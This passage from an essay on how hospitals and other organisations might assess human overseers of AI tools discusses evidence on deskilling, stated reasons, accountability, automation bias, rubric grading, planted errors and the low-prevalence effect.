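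Collins also took the test himself, after decades of studying physicists who search for gravitational waves. *Nature* reported in 2006 that nine researchers in the field compared his written answers with those of a real gravitational-wave physicist. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and two chose Collins as the physicist. One way to score such a test is to subtract the wrong guesses from the right ones and divide by the total number of judges, including those who couldn't decide. A score of 1 means every judge spotted the pretender, and a score near 0 means the judges couldn't tell. Collins's score is (0 − 2) / 9, or −0.22.

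These results are good evidence that collective tacit knowledge shows in conversation. No rulebook lists the right answers, but members can often tell when somebody lacks the knowledge. But passing shows only that a person can talk like a member. Collins can't build a detector, and a colour-blind person who passes still can't sort red wires from green ones. Collins and Evans call this fluency without practical ability *interactional expertise*.

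A hospital could use the game to test whether a new radiologist understands how her department handles doubtful AI outputs, such as when colleagues expect a phone call and when a note is enough. The game would reveal very little about whether she can spot a bleed on a scan. She would also have to play under supervision, since she could otherwise ask a chatbot to write her answers.

### Skill that AI can hide

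Some of the best data on whether AI erodes its users' skills come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate, the share of her examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma, is a good indicator of how well she searches, even though nobody knows how many she missed in a particular patient. A higher rate is associated with better cancer prevention.

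*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after four Polish centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. After the introduction, the centres used the software on some days and not on others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

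Without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per cent of 648. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. With AI, the rate was 25.3 per cent, not significantly below the original 28.4. A centre that looked only at AI-assisted work might therefore have seen no reason for concern.

The study doesn't show that AI fully made up for the loss, though. The AI-assisted rate was still three points below the original, a difference the study may have been too small to establish. The gap between the AI-assisted and unaided rates in the later period was also only three points, which could easily be chance.

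The fall may also have causes other than AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for other patients, and examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Doctors with more patients may search less carefully, and the study had no data on how long they spent withdrawing the camera, the stage at which they inspect the bowel. The patients also differed between the periods, although the fall remained after adjustment for their age and sex. Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, so some of the fall may be unusually good results returning to normal. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

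Budzyń and colleagues argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. By the same reasoning, three months of AI use was unlikely to destroy skills that had taken an average of 27.6 years to build. It seems more plausible that, as they also suggest, the doctors became less motivated and less focused without AI. That would be a fall in performance, and the underlying competence might have recovered once the doctors paid attention again.

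A Norwegian follow-up supports this reading, though not conclusively. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

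| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results after the AI was removed differed significantly from its results at the start. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, so the decline may fade once the AI is gone.

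The less experienced doctors' results are weak evidence against a loss of skill, because they gained about 17 months' experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors' results are more informative. These doctors' odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds at the start, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, but it comes from a different measure and different patients.

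Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, though the doctors may have improved with time. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that trainees who learned with AI later performed better, but the study covered only six endoscopists. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, and notes that seasonal variation might explain that study's result. It is therefore too early to conclude that AI generally makes experts lose their skills.

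The Polish study is still a good model for checking. A hospital could switch its AI tool off on randomly chosen days, if safe, and compare its radiologists' unaided results over several years. The World Economic Forum recommends regular practice without AI, just as pilots have to fly without autopilot. Those sessions could also serve as tests, though they would mainly measure readiness for handover, not the ability to catch the tool's errors.

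### What using a skill is like

With all of these methods, researchers look for a skill in what people do or say. With the micro-phenomenological interview, they instead aim to find out what a person experiences, such as what a radiologist experiences in the four seconds before she overrides the tool. The French researcher Claire Petitmengin developed the interview from the work of the psychologist Pierre Vermersch.

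The interviewer asks about one moment and helps the person relive it, perhaps by asking where she was sitting and what was on the screen. He asks *how* things happened, not *why*, because "why" invites theories. He goes over the same few seconds repeatedly, in increasing detail, and tries not to suggest answers. The radiologist might recall that her eyes stopped moving before she noticed the shadow, or that she felt slightly reluctant to click. Researchers then compare many such accounts and look for a common structure.

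Klein uses interviews to find cues in the world, and a blood test can show whether those cues mean anything. But nobody else can observe the radiologist's reluctance, so her account can't be checked. She may be remembering the reluctance, or she may have constructed it in response to the interviewer's patient questioning. The result may also depend on the interviewer's skill.

Petitmengin and colleagues addressed part of this problem in 2013 with an experiment in which people choose between two photographs of faces and the experimenter secretly hands them the one they rejected. In the original version, people missed the swap about 80 per cent of the time and explained a choice they had never made. When an interviewer helped people describe their choice, they noticed the swap 80 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that guided description makes people more aware of what they chose,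 but weaker evidence that their descriptions are accurate, because spending several minutes on a choice could help anyone remember the face.

In 2009, Petitmengin and the philosopher Michel Bitbol argued against judging a description by whether it matches an earlier experience, since no one can compare the two. They proposed judging it by how the person produced it and whether it is coherent. Their proposal has the same weakness as the CWS index. A reviewer who goes by the patient's age is coherent, and a vivid account of something that never happened might be too.

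Even with a perfect interview, it would be unclear whether the experience is part of the radiologist's competence or only accompanies it. Feeling certain, at least, is a poor sign of skill. When Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army, he felt sure he could predict how each would do. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. He and Klein conclude that correct intuitions don't feel any different from those that come from unreliable shortcuts.

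Unease may be more useful, because it can make a radiologist stop and look again. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognise an unusual situation as a sign of real expertise. If unease is how she recognises one, then it is part of her competence and should show in her behaviour. The hospital could ask her to rate her unease about each output before she decides. Suppose she accepts 200 outputs, and 8 of the 40 that made her uneasy turn out to be wrong, compared with 8 of the other 160. The outputs that made her uneasy would then be four times as likely to be wrong as the others, and the hospital should send such outputs to a colleague.

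The ratings would not measure what her unease feels like, but the hospital has no reason to care about a difference in feeling that never affects a decision. Interviewing her might still be useful if her descriptions of the experience helped trainees learn to notice the same things. Someone could test that by teaching one group of trainees with the descriptions and another without them, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with their page of instructions.

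## Whether stated reasons show how a decision was made

A rating of unease shows the hospital that something bothered the radiologist but not what it was. The hospital could ask her why she overrode the tool. This also seems like an easy way to tell apart the two reviewers whose answers matched on all 100 scans, since she would point to something on the scan and the other reviewer would have to admit that he went by a warning about a missing field.

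Her answer could be a *report* of what caused the decision, which is true or false like any other account of past events. It could also be a *justification*, a set of grounds that colleagues can examine whether or not she had them in mind at the time. The second reviewer could justify one of his correct overrides by pointing to a bleed, even though he kept his answer because of the warning. A form with one box marked "reason" leaves it unclear which of the two to enter.

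### Reasons people make up

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied it when the interviewer suggested it.

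Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart to hold one and reach the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

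Nisbett and Wilson argue that people often explain their behaviour using a general theory of what causes such behaviour, without consulting any memory of what happened. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have inferred this from why people in general enjoy parties. The best evidence is that people who had only read a description of an experiment made much the same mistakes about what caused the participants' behaviour as the participants themselves did.

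On this account, people state their reasons accurately when the real cause is noticeable and is something they would expect to be a cause. A radiologist who reports a large bleed because she saw it will probably say so. If she cleared a scan because the tool showed a low probability, or because it was the fortieth scan of her shift, she is much less likely to say so. Her stated reasons would then be least reliable about automation bias, which is what the hospital most wants to know about.

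Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their studies. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions turned out no more accurate than their subjects' reports. Some people may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. The studies also don't rule out accurate reports, for example from people who are coached or interrupted in the middle of a decision. Critics have argued that some of the group's studies used the wrong statistical tests, and a reanalysis of one found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons.

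### Explaining a choice one didn't make

The stocking study can't show which shoppers were wrong about their reasons, since about 13 of the 52 would have picked the right-hand pair by chance. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to identify individuals who were wrong, using the swapped-photograph experiment that Petitmengin later adapted. The researchers asked 120 people to pick the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs. For three of the pairs, they used a card trick to swap the chosen photograph for the other one before asking for reasons.

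People noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13 per cent) at the time, and at most 26 per cent if we include those they claimed afterwards to have noticed. Making the two faces less alike made no difference. In some cases people must have invented their explanations, because they praised features that only the substituted face had. Other explanations must have been true, because they described the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) calls this failure to notice *choice blindness* and presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's line of research. In a later version with jam and tea, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

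We can't conclude from people's choices between strangers' faces that a radiologist invents her reasons. Those choices take no training and have no consequences, so people may have had little reason to remember them. She would probably notice if a report she wrote that morning had changed from "bleed" to "clear". But a hospital could test her on copies of her old cases by reversing her decision in a few, asking her to explain each one, and seeing how often she objected. If she fluently defended decisions she had never made, the hospital would have good reason to give little weight to her explanations of old cases.

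### When thinking aloud is reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report their thinking quite well if researchers ask for the right thing at the right time. In their model, a person can put into words whatever she is attending to because it is in short-term memory. But a few seconds of other mental work can erase it, and she must then search long-term memory or fill the gaps by inference. They distinguish voicing a thought or translating an image into words from selecting or explaining thoughts, which takes extra thinking. Questions about motives usually require explanation.

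Applied to the radiologist, the model gives very different answers for different questions:

| Question | When | What the answer probably contains |
|---|---|---|
| "Say whatever you're thinking as you read this scan" | During the decision | What she is attending to, with gaps |
| "What did you notice just before you clicked?" | Seconds afterwards | Mostly memory |
| "Why did you override the tool on this patient?" | End of the shift | Memory mixed with inference |
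| "How do you decide when to trust the tool?" | Annual review | Mostly her theory of herself |

Ericsson and Simon thought most of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence came from the bottom half of this range. For example, participants were asked why they had accepted more electric shock than average. Nobody could answer that from memory, because nothing during the shocks involved a comparison with the average. Ericsson and Simon also pointed out that in Maier's experiment, everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step reported the hint, while those who did not report it said the idea had come all at once.

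When people say what they are doing as they do it, their words can match their actions closely. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting cards by a rule is much simpler than reading a scan, and a radiologist's expertise makes reasoning harder to report, because practised steps become automatic and leave nothing in short-term memory to describe. Chess grandmasters thinking aloud tend to leave out whatever led them straight to the right move. Similarly, a radiologist who recognises a bleed at once may say only "there", while a trainee talks for a minute. Scoring the recordings by how much reasoning they contain would repeat the mistake of the checklists that ranked experienced doctors below students.

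A recording is therefore better evidence of what she considered than of what she didn't. If she says "tool says clear, fine, next", the hospital has learned something it couldn't learn from a decision score. If she doesn't mention the tool, its probability may still have influenced her.

Thinking aloud is also attractive as a measure because it seems not to affect performance. A meta-analysis of 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, found that it made practically no difference to how well people did (a correlation of −0.03), although it slowed them down. Some researchers have found that it interferes with recognising faces, which may be closer to reading scans than most of the tasks in those studies. Unlike simply thinking aloud, having to describe or explain their thoughts made people do better than those who worked in silence. Asking for explanations is therefore a poor way to observe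 how people normally decide, because it changes how they decide, though it might help them decide better.

### Whether having to answer for a decision helps

The classic experiments on this point concern accountability, which means expecting to answer to somebody for one's performance. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes the problem that accountability was meant to solve. Eighty students flew simulated flights, half of them with a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students without one. On six other occasions the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average, even though they knew that their other instruments were always right. The aid still improved their overall results, from about 84 correct responses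 in 100 to 89.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues had already tested the idea with two populations in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (1996). *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* also suggests that accountability helps. In its experiment, 52 students picked out targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among accountable students.

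Professionals were harder to influence than students. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline-type pilots fly simulated flights with automated cockpits, making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they already felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But a conscientious pilot would probably both feel accountable and check, so this doesn't show that a sense of accountability improves checking. The study does suggest that a form can't easily make careless pilots conscientious. Radiologists already work under the threat of complaints and lawsuits, so they may respond more like the pilots than the students.

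The audience for a stated reason also matters. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's findings from the 1980s that accountability can reduce some biases and encourage more complex thought. In a 1999 review with Jennifer Lerner, Tetlock concluded that accountability works best when people know in advance that they will have to explain themselves and don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who learn of it only afterwards tend to defend what they have already done. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that anticipating a third party's preferences can make decisions worse. For example, staff who know that management paid a great deal for an AI tool may say they agreed with it because that is a safe reason to give.

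Being accountable for one's performance is also different from writing a reason for each decision, and the design of the form may undo the benefit of accountability. Many organisations would naturally ask for a reason only when someone overrides the system. But in a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when correcting took extra effort. If writing a reason takes the radiologist two minutes, her nine overrides in 100 scans would add 18 minutes to her work, and her 91 acceptances would add none. If missed errors are the more serious mistake, she is already too reluctant to override, and the form would make her more reluctant.

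A fairer design would ask for a few words explaining her first answer, before the tool's result appears. At ten seconds a scan, this would take about 17 minutes per 100 scans, whether or not she later agreed with the tool. It would also record her reasons before she had anything to rationalise.

Some experimental evidence also supports Nguyen's worry that having to justify a choice can lead people away from the best one. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler found that students who analysed why they liked various jams agreed less with expert tasters' rankings than students who just tasted them. The form should therefore accept "looks wrong, can't say why" and send the scan to a colleague.

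### Grading reasons

A hospital that wants to score reasons needs graders and a *rubric*, which lists the criteria and describes what earns each mark. Without a rubric, graders can disagree widely. In a 1961 American study, 53 readers graded 300 student essays on a nine-point scale, and 94 per cent of the essays received at least seven different grades.

High agreement can also mislead. Suppose two senior colleagues each judge whether 100 rationales are adequate, each passes 90, and they agree on 84. Two graders who passed 90 per cent at random would agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, as a percentage). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement beyond chance, takes this into account:

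kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

These graders' agreement was close to 0 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed that most rationales pass, but on little else.

Here too, raters can truly agree without being accurate. Johansson and colleagues had three raters score the explanations from the face experiment without knowing which came from swapped photographs. The raters were highly consistent with one another, but the explanations of choices people hadn't made were as detailed, emotional and confident as the genuine ones, and about as long (38 characters on average, against 33). A rubric that rewarded detail and confidence would have scored both kinds the same.

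Graders are tempted to reward length and fluency because they notice them first. In 2005, Les Perelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that he could usually predict the grade of sample essays for the SAT, the American college entrance test, from their length alone. One radiologist might write "thin bright rim, left side, tool missed it", while another might write three sentences about having weighed the AI output carefully in light of the full clinical picture. The second note sounds more thoughtful, but a colleague can check only the first. Useful criteria would be whether the reason names something specific, whether that thing is on the scan, and whether its presence would count against the tool's answer. Graders should also read the scan before the stated reason. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may scrutinise its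 reasoning less, and graders may well do the same with a colleague's.

Researchers can also test a stated reason by having other people apply it. Ericsson and Simon describe an experiment from the 1970s in which people learned to sort items into categories and wrote down the rule they were using. Strangers then sorted the items from the written rule alone, and their results largely matched those of the writers. A week later, the writers sorted the items using their own written rules, and their results were closer to the strangers' than to their own first attempt, so they had evidently known more than they wrote.

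In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people checking an AI assistant's answers were told that another AI assistant would later imitate their strategy and stated reasons on new questions, to see whether it could tell when the first one was wrong. One group could earn £6 if this raised accuracy by 10 per cent or more. Padding an explanation earns nothing under this scheme, which is an advantage over a rubric. However, the scheme rewards strategies that people can put into words, so an overseer whose skill is mostly perceptual would still score badly.

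### When a language model writes the reason

A radiologist could ask a chatbot to draft the rationale for her decision. Given the decision and the patient's notes, it would produce a fluent paragraph in seconds, with the right terms and perhaps a sensible mention of opposing evidence. The paragraph could get full marks on a rubric even if she never looked at the scan. It would not show why she made the decision, because the chatbot had no access to her reasons.

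A hospital might check whether a clinician copied her rationale from an AI tool by comparing it with the tool's own explanation. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) explores similarity measures like this for estimating how much AI has influenced a piece of writing. High similarity would be a reason to ask questions, but two honest descriptions of the same bleed will also look alike, and low similarity doesn't rule out copying because a chatbot can easily reword a sentence. Asking her in person is a better check. A colleague could open one of yesterday's scans and ask her to point out what her rationale describes. She should be able to do this even if she doesn't remember exactly what she was thinking.

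Machine-written reasons may also affect the decision if people see them before making it. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people judged tutoring with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Written reasoning from the AI significantly increased over-reliance, while highlighting the relevant passages had no significant effect. If a form filled the box with the tool's reasoning for the radiologist to approve, it would give her an argument for accepting the output when she should be checking it. If she uses a chatbot at all, it should tidy up a reason she has already recorded.

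### Justifications that were never reports

Defenders of reason-giving can concede nearly all of this and still argue that stated reasons let other people check a decision, even if they don't describe how it was made. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted it because the evidence supported it. Similarly, if a radiologist writes "bright rim, left side", a surgeon or another radiologist can check and dispute that claim, whatever first drew her attention to it. Her claim belongs to what Sellars called the space of reasons, in which people justify what they say. The philosopher Dan Sperber and the psychologist Hugo Mercier go further and argue that people give reasons mainly to persuade and justify, and that they are better at finding faults in other people's reasons than in their own.

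This reply is partly convincing. If the first reader gives a reason instead of just "clear", a second reader knows where to look and what would show the reason to be mistaken, and doesn't have to search the whole scan. Giving reasons also helps with decisions that have no answer key, such as the discharge letter, because a colleague can object to a reason for leaving out a warning even if no test could settle who is right.

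Stated reasons are weaker evidence in ambiguous cases, which are the ones where reasons matter most. An unclear scan nearly always contains something to cite for either decision. Suppose a radiologist is quicker to dismiss an AI tool's alerts for patients with a history of drinking. Each time, she can truthfully cite movement on the scan, since movement is common. A colleague who reviews the cases one at a time will find every justification acceptable, without learning that she would have decided differently for another patient. The pattern would appear only if somebody compared her decisions across patients, or varied the patient's history on the same scan.

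Justifications also protect patients only if somebody reads them. If an auditor reads one rationale in 500, the requirement mostly produces text that nobody checks, and staff will soon learn how little they can write.

A hospital can reasonably use short recordings of a radiologist thinking aloud, or her answers to questions asked within seconds of a decision, as evidence of what she attended to. Her written reasons can help colleagues check particular decisions, but the hospital shouldn't treat a rationale written at the end of a shift as proof of how she decided, or grade her on how well she writes. Whether writing reasons makes her a better overseer remains open, because the accountability results are mixed and mostly concern a slightly different question.

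An experiment could test both this and whether the reasons are useful to others. Practising radiologists would review the same scans, some with seeded tool errors. One group would give no reasons, a second would give reasons only when overriding the tool, and a third would write a few words with every first answer. If writing reasons sharpens judgement, d-prime should rise in the third group. If asking for reasons only for overrides merely discourages people from disagreeing with the tool, the second group's criterion should rise and its d-prime should stay the same.

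Other radiologists would then re-read 200 of the disputed scans, either with or without the first reader's reasons. She would have got 100 of these scans right and 100 wrong. Suppose the radiologists who don't see her reasons reach the correct answer on 70 scans in each group, or 140 in total. If the reasons help them judge, the total should be higher when they see the reasons. If they instead get 90 right in the first group and 50 in the second, the total is still 140, and her reasons have only persuaded them to agree with her. In that case, the hospital could remove the box and let her spend the 17 minutes on the scans.

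## Whether test scores hold in real work

Experiments like this one need many tool errors, but ordinary work may produce very few. The tool was wrong on one in five of the radiologist's 100 scans. By contrast, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which 1.47 per cent contained invented statements and 3.45 per cent left something out. At error rates this low, a hospital may struggle to tell whether an overseer is skilled or lucky.

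### Too few errors to count

Suppose a radiologist checks 1,000 outputs from a tool that is wrong on 2 per cent of them, which gives her 20 errors to catch. If she catches 14, her catch rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent, so a hospital that requires 75 per cent can't tell whether she meets its standard.

To estimate a catch rate *p* to within a margin *m* either way, the hospital needs roughly this many errors:

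n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / m²

Estimating a radiologist's 70 per cent catch rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, takes 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or 323 errors. If the tool errs in 2 per cent of its outputs, she would have to check about 16,000 of them. At 50 a day, this takes 323 working days, and the hospital may well have updated the tool by then. If one radiologist catches 80 per cent of errors and another 70 per cent, the hospital would need about 290 errors for each of them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

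The hospital would have only a rough estimate of how often she stops bad advice, but it could estimate her false-alarm rate much more precisely, because 980 of the 1,000 outputs are correct. If she needlessly overrides about 6 per cent of those, the margin of error is only 1.5 percentage points.

These calculations also assume that somebody knows which outputs were wrong. In ordinary work, an error that a reviewer accepts usually looks like a correct output in the records. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error in AI-drafted legal documents. A lawyer can look up a citation to check whether the case exists, but nothing in the draft shows that the AI left out an important case, so the lawyer can find that omission only by redoing the research.

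It may not be clear what counts as an omission. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes that found six omissions and one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. When six doctors wrote notes by hand for the six cases with omissions, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. The invention was a clear error, and all the doctors except the least experienced removed it from their notes. This is consistent with experience helping, but one error is far too few to rank six doctors.

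One alternative is to wait for errors to surface. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record the defects in AI-generated work, what kind of human review the work had received, and how long each defect took to find. This is worth doing, but it overstates how well reviewers do when some of their misses are never found. Suppose a radiologist catches 10 of 20 errors, four more are found later, and nobody notices the other six. Her recorded catch rate would be 10 of 14, or 71 per cent, although she caught only half of the errors.

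Auditing a random sample of her accepted outputs doesn't help much either. If she caught 14 of the 20 errors, six remain among roughly 980 outputs. A colleague who re-read 100 of these would find 0.6 errors on average.

### Planting errors

Airport security has an even worse shortage, since a screener may work for years without seeing a real bomb. Many countries therefore require *threat image projection*, in which software merges a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb with the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe, as she would with any other, and learns that the threat was fictional when she spots it. The software also records her hit rate, the share of projected threats that she detects. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate to take remedial training and pass a test before they screen again.

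Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, examined whether the planted threats look real. At the European airport they studied, screeners detected 88 per cent of projected threats on average. The researchers asked 51 of the screeners to rate 600 of the images. After correcting for oversampling missed threats, they found that 34 per cent of the images looked unrealistic. Some showed an object that seemed to pass through another, such as the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. When the threat lay among loose items in a tray, 65 per cent of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 8 per cent of the images of bags.

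Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that hit rates probably overstate how well screeners would detect real threats. Even if screeners caught every unrealistic image, their overall hit rate of 88 per cent means they also caught about 82 per cent of the rest (54 out of every 66). But real threats could be harder to spot than any of the projected ones, and screeners see so few that they may not know what a real one looks like. The case for using hit rates to compare screeners is stronger, because those with higher rates also do better on a separate certification test.

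A hospital could do something similar by altering some of its tool's outputs before the doctor sees them. The hospital would then know the right answer, even when the error is an omission. For example, it could delete the warning about blood thinners from a good discharge letter and see whether the doctor puts it back. The software would have to restore the correct version as soon as the doctor had decided, so that no planted error reached a patient.

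Researchers already use planted errors to test AI reviewers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs, some of which contained one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine lines.

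These results are about software, not people, and nobody yet knows how closely Litvak's errors resemble the mistakes in real papers. They still suggest that a test of human overseers should include errors of omission. It should also allow as much checking as the job does, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the reviewer had no time to look.

### How planting errors changes the overseer

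People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are equally easy to see. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched hundreds of images and missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 per cent when a tenth did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. In a 2007 follow-up with X-ray images of bags, people missed 20 per cent of targets when half the images contained one and 46 per cent when 2 per cent did.

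Professional bag screeners are also more likely to miss weapons when weapons are rare. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested such screeners in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners looked at five sets of X-rays, and weapons were common only in the fourth. They detected a larger share of the weapons in that set, and the improvement carried over into the fifth.

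Planting errors makes errors more common, which can improve the performance it is meant to measure. The table shows the effect of planting errors among 1,000 real outputs, 20 of which are already wrong.

| Errors planted per 1,000 real outputs | Share of all outputs that are wrong | Real outputs checked by the time she has seen 323 planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 16,150 |
| 100 | 11% | 3,230 |
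| 500 | 35% | 646 |

A quick test has to include errors more often than they occur in real work, because planting them at their natural rate saves no time. This makes the test very unlike the real job, so a radiologist who does well in a one-day test full of errors may do considerably worse in routine work.

Airports largely avoid this problem by projecting fake threats all the time. The screener's score then measures her performance under her normal working conditions, and if the planted threats make her more alert, passengers benefit. A hospital that planted errors only during an annual assessment would measure its staff at a level of alertness that patients rarely get. Chen and Howe, who studied breast screening, cite evidence that the benefit of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images.

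Constant planting has its own side effects. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had students search for a T or an O among similar letters. In one experiment, they added extra trials that mostly contained one of the two letters. Students' detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent, while detection of the other rose from 66.9 to 69.9, which could easily be chance. In another experiment, detection of a letter that never appeared in the extra trials did not improve. Eye tracking suggested that the gains came from students looking first at items that resembled the letter they had been seeing, since they didn't search more of the display.

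If a hospital tests its radiologists only by planting cases in which the AI tool has missed a bleed, they may get better at finding missed bleeds but no better at noticing that the tool has highlighted the wrong side of the brain. Their higher scores would give a misleading picture of their oversight in general. They would be especially likely to miss very rare errors. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game about airport screening in which players spotted 92 per cent of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

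Planting errors may also make people more willing to raise an alarm without making them better at telling right from wrong. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared the usual practice, in which two people read every image, with a new one, in which a single reader also saw extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. In the more realistic of two experiments, readers in the new system found more of the simulated tumours but also raised more false alarms, and their d-prime was about the same. The experiments had only 13 or 14 initial readers, none of them radiologists. In Becker and colleagues' study, students raised too few false alarms to calculate d-prime. It is still unclear whether planting errors makes overseers better at telling right from wrong, and a hospital that plants errors should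 track false alarms as well as catches.

The low-prevalence effect may also be smaller in some kinds of work. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their answers, apparently because the misses came from a habit of pressing "no" too quickly. Chen and Howe report that allowing corrections helps in easy searches but not in difficult ones. An "undo" button might therefore help a radiologist who clicked "accept" by reflex, but not one who never saw the bleed.

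### Scores that become targets

Even a sound measure can become unreliable once people have a reason to raise their scores. The psychologist Donald Campbell wrote in the 1970s that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort what it is supposed to monitor. The economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy in 1975, writing that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its popular form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

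Campbell's law describes people corrupting a measure, but Goodhart's law can apply even when nobody cheats. The programmers in the coding experiment spent nearly twice as long on the silent defects they fixed as on those they missed. If their employer had required everyone to spend ten minutes, the careless programmers would have waited out the time, and time spent would no longer have distinguished them from the careful ones.

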